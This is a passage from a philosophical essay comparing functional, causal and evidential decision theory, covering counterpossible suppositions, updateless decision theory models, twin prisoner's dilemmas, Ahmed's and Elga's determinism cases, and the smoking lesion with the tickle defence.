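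Even if Levi and Spohn were right, their view would do little for FDT. An omniscient agent would not need a credence in line 3, "I will take one box", but the probability axioms would still require her to be certain of line 1, even while she deliberates, because it is a truth about a program. Schwarz notes in his comments on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* that some philosophers hold a related view, that deliberating agents should treat their acts as giving them no evidence about the past. If they are right, EDT also recommends taking both boxes, which removes one way of defending one-boxing.

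### Supposing that a function returns something else

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that FDT relies on counterpossibles, and say that its main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a good account of them. But they think the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians regularly reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may well be contradictory.

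This analogy fails for a logically omniscient agent. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat its falsehood as a possibility, but an omniscient agent is more like a mathematician who has to say what would happen if 7 were even.

Schwarz raises three worries about such suppositions. One comes from how mathematicians treat them. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive consequences until they reach a contradiction. Everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If FDT's suppositions work this way, supposing that D returned "two boxes" would imply that the second box is empty, that it contains a million dollars, and that it contains a round square, so FDT could not rank any options.

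Schwarz also worries that if the agent accepts only some of what follows from her supposition, her revised credences would no longer be probabilities. She would presumably remain certain of elementary arithmetic, because an agent who is unsure whether 0 equals 1 can't calculate anything. But elementary arithmetic entails that D returns "one box", which she is supposing to be false. So she would be certain of the premises of a valid argument while giving its conclusion a probability of zero. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT can use a theorem of James Joyce's that derives the rule of maximizing expected utility from more basic constraints on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that an agent's credences stay coherent when she supposes something.

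Schwarz also worries about what else would change if D returned a different output in Newcomb's problem. We have a fairly good idea of how to suppose that someone struck a match at noon, which is an event at a particular time and place. A function has no location, so it is unclear whether D would still return the same outputs in every other problem. If it would not, FDT might recommend an act in one problem because of the benefits of changing D's output in another. In Schwarz's example, a man is sure that having children would make him miserable, but he values his own existence and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that he have children.

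Yudkowsky and Soares have a partial answer to the first two worries. They do not think of a supposition as a complete possible world. They compare it to notes on scratch paper, which can leave almost everything out. In their formal definition, the agent starts with a graph that contains a few variables and a rule for how each one responds to the variables with arrows into it. In Newcomb's problem, the rule for the second box might be:

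| If F, the output of D, is | Probability that box 2 is full |
|---|---|
| "one box" | 0.99 |
| "two boxes" | 0.01 |

Intervening on F selects a row of this table, even if the agent is certain that F is "one box", because the calculation never divides by the probability of F. The graph also contains no axioms of arithmetic that could contradict the supposition. We can therefore state FDT for an omniscient agent in this limited sense: if she has this graph, she can calculate that two-boxing is worth $11,000, as in the ordinary version of the problem.

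But it is hard to see where she would get the second row. She can't derive it from logic, because logic implies either nothing or everything about what would happen if D returned "two boxes". She can't observe it either. Pearl's work on causation explains how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has explained how to discover subjunctive dependence. They describe this as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

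How much this matters depends on the case. If another machine runs D on the same input, it seems natural to say that a different output from D would appear in both places. This is much less clear if the machine only runs something like D. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) raise this problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, even though they favor theories of this kind. They can add a random variable to the graph to represent an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite, but they have no general method for programs that correlate with the agent's without referring to it. A hostile blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that there is no fact about whether the other program's output would change along with D's. Both outputs are fixed by mathematics, so supposing that one is different doesn't settle whether the other is.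 This looks like a better objection than the one about round squares, because an agent who avoids the round squares by using a small graph still has to decide what to put in it.

### Supposing that one is a different agent

Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses A in her present situation, rather than suppose that her decision function D returns A. This claim is contingent, since there are possible agents who choose each option, so an omniscient agent can consider it. She holds D's output fixed and imagines that her brain runs a function other than D.

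Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar idea and conclude that it does not avoid the difficulty. The predictor predicts what D will do. If the agent imagines running another program while the prediction stays the same, she ignores the link between choice and prediction that FDT is meant to respect. If she imagines that the prediction changes to match, she must again ask what the predictor would predict if D behaved differently.

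Their argument seems too quick, because it doesn't account for how the predictor came to predict D. She may have scanned the agent's brain. In that case, if the brain had been running another program, she would have scanned that program and predicted its output, and nothing about this is impossible. The argument does work if the predictor got her copy of D from somewhere else, since changing the agent's brain would not change that copy.

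The new supposition is also ambiguous. The agent might ask what would have been different if her brain had run another program, which is a causal supposition, or what she would expect to find if she learned that it runs a different one, which is an evidential supposition. Either reading requires giving up part of FDT, but a different part in each case.

Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli develop the causal version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. For each ordinary variable, their graphs have a further variable that determines how the ordinary one behaves. The one for the agent's act is her decision rule. CDT intervenes on the act, but an agent can also intervene on the rule:

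U(r) = Σ P(s | do(Rule = r)) × u(r, s)

Here r is a rule such as "take one box", and u(r, s) is how good it is for the agent to follow that rule when s is true. This is updateless CDT, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem because arrows run from the rule to both the prediction and the act. An omniscient agent can use this theory without supposing anything impossible, as long as she treats the rule as a physical fact about what her own machine does.

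On that reading of the rule, however, updateless CDT defects against a twin. In MacDermott and colleagues' example, the twins have identical source code. To change what both machines do, the agent has to suppose that the code compiles differently wherever it exists, which is a supposition about logic. The two readings also differ in how an agent could learn a rule's effects. If the rule is physical, one could assign rules at random to similar agents and record how they do. On the logical reading, according to the paper, we do not yet know how an agent could learn what she needs to know, even in principle.

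The evidential version keeps the verdict about twins. Jessica Taylor, in *Two Alternatives to Logical Counterfactuals*, imagines a robot that learns that its source code is A and then takes action X. Later it runs A and finds that A outputs X, as it had to. Taylor argues that if the robot had taken action Y, its source code would have been something else, perhaps B, and it would have seen B when it looked. This doesn't require a world in which A outputs Y. Instead, the programmers would have written different code, and the difference would ultimately trace back to different initial conditions or different random events.

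An agent who doesn't know which program her brain runs can reason this way fairly easily, because all her uncertainty is about her brain. If she knows it is either a one-boxing program or a two-boxing one, learning that it is the one-boxing program would make her nearly sure that the second box is full, so she prefers to be running that program. If she is also sure that a twin runs the same program, she will prefer to be running one that cooperates.

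An agent's program may correlate with things that do not compute her decision function, which is a problem for this repair. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines a gene that is common among two-boxers, and a predictor who tests for the gene. If the agent learned that she runs a one-boxing program, that would be good news, because she would probably lack the gene. The repaired theory therefore recommends one-boxing. FDT is supposed to recommend two-boxing, since a genetic test does not compute her decision function. The post concludes that the repair turns FDT into updateless EDT. It also considers a patch that counts only what the agent would learn about the outputs of other algorithms. This would exclude the gene, but not a computer program that tests for the gene and acts on the result.

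Taylor expects the proposal to have a lot in common with EDT. MacDermott and colleagues think this similarity may not matter much, because updateless EDT seems to differ from FDT only in problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined. But Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as an improvement on EDT partly because it ignores correlations like the one with the gene. If an omniscient agent can reach FDT's verdicts about predictors and twins only by taking such correlations into account, she is following a different theory.

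Demski, in the comments under Taylor's post, worries that the imagined worlds might differ from the real one in irrelevant ways. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays $5. A world in which its program goes right anyway might be very unusual, and going right might pay $100 there. The robot could then go right for no good reason. Taylor answers that FDT's alternative is stranger still. If a robot built to maximize its winnings went right, it would be more reasonable to conclude that the robot had some other goal than to conclude that going right maximized its winnings. Both points seem fair, and Taylor does not claim to have a finished theory.

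Taylor's post describes a second alternative, in which there are no facts about what would have happened. The agent considers only material conditionals, which are informative because she has not yet worked out what she will do. Once she has, every conditional about her other options is trivially true. This may be a good account of how limited agents deliberate, but an agent who knows both her program and its output would have nothing to compare.

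### Keeping one's own choice unprovable

The remaining repairs keep the supposition about the agent's own program but stop her from proving it false. They belong to updateless decision theory (UDT), Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT, in which an agent chooses a policy by considering what would logically follow if her algorithm adopted it. Vladimir Slepnev gave an exact version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. It can also determine whether a statement has a proof, because one can write a program that stops only when it finds such a proof.

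Slepnev's agent is a program, A, in a world that is also a program, and it does the following:

1. If the proof system proves that A will not take some act, take that act.
2. Otherwise, for each act, find a proof of what utility it leads to.
3. Take the act with the highest utility.

Step 1 is known as the chicken rule because the agent plays chicken with the universe. In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs A once to decide whether to put the million in the box and again to decide what to pay out. One can easily prove from the world program's code that the payoff is $1,000,000 if A takes one box and $1,000 if A takes two.

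The system might also contain a spurious proof, for instance that one-boxing leads to a payoff of $42. It would then have proved that one-boxing leads to both $42 and $1,000,000, and it could conclude that A does not take one box. By the chicken rule, A would immediately take one box, so the system would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if the system proves only truths, there are no spurious proofs, and A takes one box. By the same reasoning, A cooperates with another player that runs the same program. FDT is supposed to recommend both choices, and here they follow from a complete formal definition.

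However, the definition does not describe a logically omniscient agent. The argument just given shows that A takes one box, so this is a logical truth. But the argument assumes that the proof system proves only truths, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency. The agent knows everything that its system proves, but it does not know its own choice. Giving it the missing knowledge would not fix this. Suppose we changed step 1 to "if it is true that A will not take some act, take that act". Since A takes only one act, there is always another that it will not take, and the rule would require A to take that one instead, so no program can follow the rule.

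Soares and Fallenstein describe a version without the chicken rule. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first policy it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. If the system proved that the agent would not adopt some policy, it would also prove, trivially, that the policy leads to the best outcome. The agent would then adopt it, which contradicts the proof. The order of the search therefore replaces the chicken rule. They cite Benson-Tilsen (2014), who restated Slepnev's model formally, for this argument.

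The procedure loses this protection when it evaluates anything other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always outputs "Low", in a world where "High" would pay 3, "Med" 2 and "Low" 1. The system can prove that this program never outputs "Med". It can therefore prove that if the program outputs "Med", the payoff is 3, so the procedure may select "Med" as the best choice available. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what such a program should do, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent. An omniscient observer has the same problem with every program, including her own, because she knows what each one outputs.

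Modal UDT translates the same idea into provability logic, which has a symbol for "it is provable that". It needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule, and an ordinary computer can run it. But it applies only to worlds that can be written as formulas of that logic, and the physical world does not look like one of them. Chance is a further obstacle for all these agents. If a predictor is right only 99% of the time, nobody can prove that one-boxing leads to a million dollars. Soares and Fallenstein note that the agent would have to calculate expected utility conditional on adopting each policy, and for every policy but one that condition is false. So these models do give FDT-like recommendations without ill-defined suppositions, but only to agents who don't know the logical truth that matters most to them, which is what they themselves will do.

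### Whether CDT needs impossible suppositions too

Yudkowsky and Soares think CDT is no better off, and they title their discussion of it "Impossible Interventions". Suppose a CDT agent leaves Newcomb's problem with $1,000 after facing a predictor who is never wrong. If asked what would have happened had he taken one box, he says he would have got nothing, because the second box was empty. His answer describes a scenario in which a perfect predictor has made a mistake.

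Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the two theories in a deterministic world. An FDT agent imagines her function returning different outputs, though it can return only one. A deterministic CDT agent likewise imagines her body doing different things, though it can do only one. They argue that if the FDT agent is mistaken to think she controls her function's output, the CDT agent is equally mistaken to think she controls her body.

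Schwarz rejects the comparison. The draft he refereed said that CDT has us imagine a different act while holding the behavior of the decision function fixed. He replies that when we consider what would happen if someone took one box, we ordinarily imagine that her decision function outputs "one box" as well. He doubts that even Pearl's version of CDT requires anything impossible, and he is sure that Lewis's and Joyce's do not.

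Schwarz's reply relies on a harmless ambiguity in "her decision function". The phrase could mean D, which could not have had a different output, or whatever function her brain happens to run, which could have had a different output if her brain had been different. CDT needs only the second reading. If we insist that a causal decision theorist must hold fixed that the agent's brain runs D, since the agent's act does not cause this, then the theorist has to imagine that D returns "one box" and the body takes two anyway. Such a malfunction is possible. Similarly, an infallible predictor could make a mistake without contradiction, because it is not a logical truth that she never does.

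Yudkowsky and Soares are right that CDT agents consider scenarios they are certain will not occur, and perhaps right that this is a bad way to make decisions. But being certain that a scenario will not occur doesn't make it logically impossible. Determinism provides an example. In *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz describes a puzzle about what would have happened if a person in a deterministic world had acted differently. It seems that no law of nature would have been broken and that the beginning of the universe would have been the same, but apparently these can't both be right. Many philosophers think that giving up either one makes trouble for CDT. Still, the laws and the beginning of the universe could both have been different, so an agent who knows every logical truth can consistently imagine either change, even if she knows exactly what the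 laws and initial conditions are.

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski argued that CDT, too, must eventually deal with impossible suppositions because "physics is math". If the universe is a mathematical object, then supposing that a physical event went differently is supposing that some mathematical fact was different. Another commenter replied that we can specify a physical system mathematically and still ask a well-defined question about what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and said that he no longer endorsed the argument, because "physics is math" was not enough to make the point.

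A small universe illustrates the reply. Its state is a number that starts at 1 and doubles every second, giving 1, 2, 4, 8. If the third number had been 5, the fourth would have been 10. We work this out by replacing the third number and applying the same rule, much as in CDT we put a different act into the world and work out what it would cause. We don't have to suppose that twice 2 is 5. But if we suppose that the doubling function itself returned 5 when given 2, we would need to know what it returned when given 5, and we could no longer use the doubling rule to find out, because we have supposed that rule to be false.

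## Physical twins

Newcomb's problem needs a being with an unexplained talent for prediction. The prisoner's dilemma between twins does not, so it is a simpler place to begin the test. Schwarz describes two prisoners, Twinky and her clone, who sit in separate rooms and care only about their own sentences. Each can stay silent or confess:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year each | Twinky 10 years, clone 0 |
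| Twinky confesses | Twinky 0 years, clone 10 | 5 years each |

If the clone does the same as Twinky with probability p, whichever act Twinky chooses, EDT compares these expected sentences:

Silent: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10 = 10 − 9p years

Confess: p × 5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 5p years

Staying silent gives Twinky the shorter expected sentence when p, the probability that her clone makes the same choice, exceeds 10/14, or about 0.71. If p is 0.99, she can expect 1.09 years by staying silent and 4.95 years by confessing.

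CDT instead uses her credence q that the clone stays silent, which is the same for both options because her act has no effect on the clone:

Silent: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 10 = 10 − 9q years

Confess: q × 0 + (1 − q) × 5 = 5 − 5q years

Confessing saves Twinky 5 − 4q years. This is one year if the clone is certain to stay silent and five if the clone is certain to confess, so CDT recommends confessing for every value of q. FDT recommends silence because the clone computes the same decision function, so Twinky is in effect choosing for both of them.

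Two CDT agents therefore serve five years each, and two FDT agents serve one year each. Schwarz thinks confessing is rational, but he takes this difference in outcomes seriously because similar situations are common and probably were throughout human evolution. He suggests agents could get the same benefit by caring about each other. If Twinky minded the clone's years in prison as much as her own, she would want to minimize the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten otherwise. Silence would then never be worse than confessing, so a CDT agent could choose it. This may be a good way to design agents, but it leaves open what a selfish Twinky should do.

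### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the two puzzles are the same. He replaces the prison sentences with money. Each prisoner can take $1,000, and if he leaves it, his partner receives $1,000,000. Each can then describe his situation as follows:

1. I can take $1,000 or leave it.
2. I may also get $1,000,000, but nothing I do now affects whether I get it.
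3. I get the $1,000,000 if and only if my partner leaves his $1,000.

Newcomb's problem has the same first two features. Its third is that the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that he will leave the thousand. Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice does not affect it. Nobody needs to form a belief about the agent, provided the million depends on some process that could support a prediction. One such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of his situation and see what it does. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as a fellow prisoner.

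EDT and CDT can disagree even when the replica is not very reliable. They disagree whenever its average reliability exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. With these sums the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for Newcomb's predictor. Twinky's threshold is higher because her stakes are closer in size. Her payoffs also differ slightly in form, since confessing saves her one year or five depending on what the clone does, whereas the $1,000 is worth the same in either case. But in both problems a dominance argument conflicts with a correlation.

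Lewis would betray his partner "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", even if he were certain that they would choose alike, because his partner either betrays him or does not, regardless of what Lewis does. One might object that a prisoner who is certain of a match has already ruled out two of the four outcomes, including the one where he betrays his partner and his partner stays silent. Without that temptation, there seems to be no dilemma.

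### Twins who know every logical truth

Now suppose that technicians made the clone by copying Twinky's brain, that both prisoners know this, and that both are logically omniscient. Twinky can still be unsure which program the technicians copied and whether the copy is exact. Suppose she is 60% confident that her brain runs a program that outputs "silent" on her present inputs, and 40% confident that it runs one that outputs "confess". Either way, she is 95% confident that the clone runs the same program, and she thinks a copying fault would have given it the other program. Her credence that the clone will stay silent is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59.

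| | Expected sentence if silent | Expected sentence if she confesses |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | 1.45 years | 4.75 years |
| CDT | 4.69 years | 2.05 years |

None of these figures reflects ignorance of mathematics, and the dominance argument does not rely on such ignorance either. It assumes only that Twinky's act has no effect on the clone's and that confessing shortens her sentence whatever the clone does. Even if she knew exactly which program both brains run and had deduced that both prisoners will confess, staying silent would still, according to CDT, add five years to her sentence.

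FDT needs one of the repairs already described before it can recommend an act to her. If she uses a small graph in which the output of her decision function leads to an act in both rooms, with a 5% chance of a copying fault, she gets the same values as under EDT. She also gets them if she asks what she would expect on learning that her brain runs a program that stays silent, because she would expect the clone to run it too. The physical reading of the decision-rule graphs instead recommends confessing, but it is a version of CDT and drops the link between the rooms that FDT was meant to preserve. Any repair that keeps the link recommends silence, so CDT and FDT still disagree when the prisoners' only uncertainty is empirical.

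### When the twins cannot differ

The case against CDT looks strongest when the twins cannot choose differently. Suppose that they are identical programs in a deterministic simulation, with identical inputs, and that each cares only about her own money. Each can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for herself. If a CDT agent is 99% confident that her twin will take the $1,000, she values sending the million at $10,000 and taking the thousand at $11,000. Yet she is certain that if she sends the million, she will receive a million. It seems odd for her to base her choice on the $10,000 figure when she knows that she should not expect that amount if she sends the million.

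Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) gives an early argument of this kind. A traveller in a symmetrical, deterministic universe meets his double. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too, and a second bird dies. Leslie accepts that the traveller does not cause the second death, but thinks he can still ensure it. Leslie calls this relation "quasi-causation" and argues that it is just as good as causation for getting things done.

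Leslie then puts himself in a prisoner's dilemma with a computer replica. He tests it by biting his tongue, waving his arms and making sudden feints towards a button, and the replica copies him every time. He thinks it would be absurd to confess after this. Suppose instead that an actor were imitating him, with a small chance of making a mistake. A table of the four outcomes would still show that confessing does better in each column. Leslie admits that the table makes the argument look impressive, but he thinks following it would be a mistake, because pushing the button would usually make the actor push his. He says the dominance argument treats the two choices as entirely disconnected, when they are disconnected only causally.

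A causal decision theorist can accept all of Leslie's predictions about the replica and still reject the comparison with the actor. The actor pushes his button because he sees Leslie push one, whereas the replica would have pushed its button even if someone had grabbed Leslie's arm at the last moment. The actor example shows that dominance reasoning fails when the outcomes in the table depend on the agent's act, but it is disputed whether the replica's choice depends on Leslie's act in the relevant way.

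CDT can run into trouble even when the twins' interests don't conflict. Schwarz, in *Ah, sh, push it!*, discusses a game devised by Reed Richter. Two exact duplicates in a deterministic universe each have a button. If both push, they get 10 euros each. If only one pushes, they get 100 euros each, and if neither does, they lose 1,000 euros each. Since duplicates always do the same thing, it seems obvious that they should push. But under CDT, an agent who is nearly certain that her duplicate will push should not push. Once she decides against pushing, she expects her duplicate not to push either, and under CDT she should then push after all. The options have equal expected value only when she is about 92% confident that her duplicate will push.

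Richter replied under Schwarz's post that anyone who knows she will push, and thinks pushing is rational, has given up simple CDT. Schwarz answered that a causal decision theorist can deny that a rational agent would be so confident about her own choice in this game. He admitted that this leaves a difficulty, because she eventually has to act, and pushing and not pushing are then equally good according to CDT. This game is harder for CDT than the prisoner's dilemma because a causal decision theorist cannot appeal to dominance here.

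### What causal decision theorists hold fixed

*Decision-making under determinism* points out that a CDT agent in a deterministic world cannot hold fixed everything her act does not affect. The past and the laws of nature together entail what she will do, so she has to let one of them vary. This is the source of the puzzle about determinism mentioned earlier.

Arif Ahmed turned this difficulty into an objection to CDT. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a woman called Suzie, who believes in determinism, has to choose between two bets on a proposition P:

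| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

P is true if and only if the world was already in a state yesterday that would lead Suzie to take Bet 2. Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, and she cannot affect yesterday, so CDT seems to recommend it. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. Like the twin's choice, yesterday's state of the world matches her choice without being an effect of it, and the case involves no algorithm or unproved theorem.

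Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proves that no small adjustment will remove the conflict. He considers every theory that values an act by the outcome to expect on the supposition that the agent performs it, however the theory interprets "supposition". Let D be a deterministic theory of physics that an agent thinks is probably true. In one problem, she affirms D by raising her hand and denies it by keeping her hand down, and she cares only about being right. Surely she should raise it. In another problem, she gets a large prize if H is true, where H says that the state of the world in 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand now. She also gets a small bonus for keeping her hand down. The dominance argument tells her to keep it down. Write P-up and P-down for her credences on the supposition that her hand goes up or stays down:

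1. P-up(D) is at most P-up(H), because if D is true and her hand goes up, H is true.
2. P-up(H) is at most P-down(H). Otherwise, a large enough prize would make it better to raise her hand.
3. P-down(H) is at most P-down(not D), because if her hand stays down, H can be true only if D is false.
4. So P-up(D) is at most P-down(not D), and affirming D is no better than denying it.

The theory therefore cannot give both recommendations that causal decision theorists want. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, tries to avoid this result by denying that the agent must evaluate both problems by supposition from the same initial credences, while others accept it.

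Some philosophers, including Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce, say that choices like Suzie's are not genuine decisions. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, object that Sobel's argument would apply to every choice in a deterministic world. Joyce avoids this by restricting the point to cases where the payoffs depend on facts that settle the act. Sandgren and Williamson reply that we can still give good advice in those cases. Suppose one of three hypotheses about the past is true:

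| | P (settles that she takes A2) | Q (settles that she takes A1) | R (settles that she takes A1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | −100 | 200 |
| A2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who is practically certain of Q should take A2, and someone who is practically certain of R should take A1. A theory on which neither has a decision to make fails to account for what they disagree about.

Sandgren and Williamson propose dropping any outcome that the agent is certain she could bring about only by breaking a law of nature, and then applying CDT to the rest. In Ahmed's case, Bet 1 can then only lose a dollar and Bet 2 can only win, so Suzie takes Bet 2. They do not discuss twins, but the same reasoning seems to apply to an agent who is certain that she and her twin are exact deterministic duplicates with the same inputs. She could confess while her twin stays silent only if a law failed or the copying had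 gone differently. Once the two mismatched outcomes are dropped, she compares one year if both stay silent with five if both confess, and stays silent.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment reaches a similar position by a different argument. He thinks an agent should evaluate each option by assuming that the option is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. It follows that she should use EDT if she is certain those facts settle what she will do, CDT if she is certain they do not, and a weighted average of the two if she is unsure. So for deterministic twins, Kment's theory recommends silence, as FDT does, but it does not use decision functions.

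These theories may give different advice about twins who are only almost certain to match. Sandgren and Williamson leave open whether an agent who is 99% sure that an outcome would break a law should drop that outcome. If she should drop only outcomes she is certain would break a law, a tiny doubt about the copying could change her choice from silence to confession. Leslie would find this hard to accept, because he argues that a replica that errs 8% of the time still gives an agent good reason to cooperate, whether the errors come from an irregular power supply or a crude model.

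Another response is to revise the theory of counterfactuals. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame CDT's bias against deterministic theories on the usual method of assessing counterfactuals. Schwarz notes that if the past counterfactually depends on the present, as Cian Dorr argues, a counterfactual version of CDT agrees with Ahmed about the bets. It is less clear that this helps with the twin case, because if Twinky had acted differently, the past might have differed only in some microscopic way that changed her act but not the clone's.

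### Twins who share something else

So far the twins have shared a program. EDT does not care what they share, as long as they match often enough, and CDT recommends confessing in any case, at least in its standard form. For FDT it makes a great deal of difference:

| What the twins share | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program and inputs | Silent | Confess | Silent |
| Genes only | Silent if p exceeds 0.71 | Confess | Confess |
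| Upbringing | Silent if p exceeds 0.71 | Confess | Silent if it gave them the same decision procedure |
| Nearly the same program | Silent if p exceeds 0.71 | Confess | Disputed |

Shared genes are a common cause, like the gene for scholarship in Nozick's story. If Twinky and an ordinary identical twin both carry a gene that makes people keep quiet, Twinky's silence is evidence that her sister will be silent. A genetic test could screen off this correlation, and then EDT would also recommend confessing. A shared upbringing might work the same way, or it might teach both sisters to reason through the same steps, and then FDT would treat them more like copies. The sisters could not work out which of these happened by logic alone, because it is an empirical question.

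One thought experiment challenges FDT with "genetic decision theory", which counts everyone with the same genes as one agent and recommends the act that would be best if all of them performed it. Identical twins who follow this theory in a Prisoner's Dilemma both stay silent and serve one year each, so the theory "outperforms" CDT in that game. Few people would regard this as a reason to identify with their genes. Similarly, FDT's success against a copy does not seem to be, by itself, a reason to identify with one's algorithm.

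The obvious reply is that genetic twins can choose differently. If one follows genetic decision theory and the other follows CDT, the first serves ten years and the second goes free. Even if identical twins matched 60% of the time, the expected sentence would be 4.6 years for silence and 3 for confession. Genetic decision theory ignores this because it treats a match as guaranteed. Exact copies with the same inputs do choose the same way, so the algorithmic conception of the agent gives better predictions than the genetic one.

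This is a good reply for FDT against genetic decision theory, but it doesn't help against CDT, because a CDT agent need not be wrong about her copy. She can accept any bet about what she and her copy will do that an FDT agent would accept.

More knowledge would do little to settle the disagreement. If the clone's program differs from Twinky's in one line, and she knows both programs and their inputs, she can deduce whether the outputs match. She still has to decide whether to suppose that both outputs change when she considers a different choice. FDT's answer, that both change, is more natural for exact copies, but a causal decision theorist with the same information can still suppose that only one changes. The two sides disagree about what an agent may vary when she compares her options, and they can do so while knowing every logical truth.

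## The smoking lesion

CDT and FDT disagree about twins because something outside the agent computes her decision function. The smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, has no such second computation, but the agent's act is still correlated with something she cares about. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, and smokers get lung cancer more often than other people only because a lesion causes both a liking for smoking and, separately, cancer. The agent can neither observe nor change whether she has the lesion. She would enjoy smoking and must decide whether to do it.

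Almost everyone who accepts the story's assumptions thinks she should smoke. Those assumptions can be hard to accept because real cigarettes cause cancer. *Smoking Lesion*, a short reference article, calls the example "needlessly confusing" and recommends an equivalent one about toxoplasmosis, but philosophers have mostly kept using the smoking version.

Some invented figures show how the theories differ. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of other people have the lesion, and that cancer develops in 80% of people with the lesion and 5% of people without it. Then:

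P(cancer | smoke) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.725

P(cancer | abstain) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125

Yudkowsky and Soares assign a value of $1,000 to smoking and $1,000,000 to not dying of cancer. If every cancer is fatal, the expected value under EDT is $276,000 for smoking and $875,000 for abstaining, so EDT seems to recommend abstaining. CDT uses the agent's credence that she will get cancer, which is the same for both acts because smoking has no effect on it. Under CDT, smoking is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more than abstaining, however likely she thinks cancer is.

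### Why FDT agrees with CDT

FDT also recommends smoking. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) describe it as structurally very close to CDT, except that it also counts a fact as downstream of the agent's choice if the fact depends on the output of her decision procedure. The prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on that output, but the lesion does not, because it does not compute or model anyone's decisions.

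The lesion makes people more likely to smoke by affecting their desires, which are among the inputs to their decision functions. It does not affect what those functions return for a given input. When an FDT agent who likes smoking considers abstaining, she supposes that her function returns "abstain" for someone with her desires. This would not change who has those desires, or who has the lesion.

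Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued that a rational agent must either take two boxes and smoke or take one box and abstain, because in both problems something she cannot affect determines whether she gets the million or the cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a thought experiment in which someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take one box, made before the prediction, and the other to abstain from smoking, made before any cancer spreads. She would eagerly make the first commitment because it makes a full box much more likely. She would refuse the second because it would deprive her of the pleasure of smoking without improving her health. So even a causal decision theorist should recognize a difference between a lesion and a predictor, though she can still say that it matters only before the prediction.

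CDT and FDT agree about the smoking lesion, where the agent is unsure about her own body but not about mathematics. They also agree if she is bad at mathematics, so making her logically omniscient doesn't resolve any disagreement. The case therefore isn't evidence that the theories disagree only because of logical uncertainty. Nor does it show that they agree whenever the only unknown facts are empirical, since they disagree about the twins even then. A better explanation of both cases is that the theories disagree when something besides the agent's own act, such as the act of a copy in the next room, depends on the function she computes. They agree about the lesion because it doesn't depend on that function.

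### The tickle defence

Some philosophers think that EDT, properly applied, recommends smoking as well. Their main argument is Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", which starts by asking how the lesion gets people to smoke. The most plausible answer is that it gives them a craving, and an agent can usually tell whether she has a craving. If she notices one, she has already received the bad news about the lesion, and acting on the craving tells her nothing more:

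P(lesion | craving and smoke) = P(lesion | craving)

The craving screens off smoking from the lesion. Suppose in the invented example that only people with the craving smoke, that a few people with the craving abstain, and that the lesion is equally common among the smokers and these abstainers. An agent who notices the craving should then be 90% confident that she has the lesion, whether or not she smokes. Her chance of cancer is 72.5% either way, so under EDT smoking is worth $276,000 and abstaining $275,000.

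Eells thought the same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem. As Isaacs and Levinstein describe his view, the agent's beliefs and desires are the basis of both the prediction and her choice, and she can feel their influence before she acts. EDT would then recommend taking two boxes.

The example also raises a question about the argument that EDT must be right because its followers get richer. In the invented population, people who abstain average $875,000 and people who smoke average $276,000, but this comparison mixes people who have the craving with people who do not. Among people with the craving, smokers do better by $1,000. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make a similar complaint about Frank Arntzenius's example, in which a predictor forecasts whether agents will win or lose their bets, and followers of EDT tend to lose money in the long run. They argue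 that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts and that the example is subtly incoherent. In his review of FDT, Schwarz finds their argument convincing that a medical case would have to be highly unusual for EDT to recommend the wrong act.

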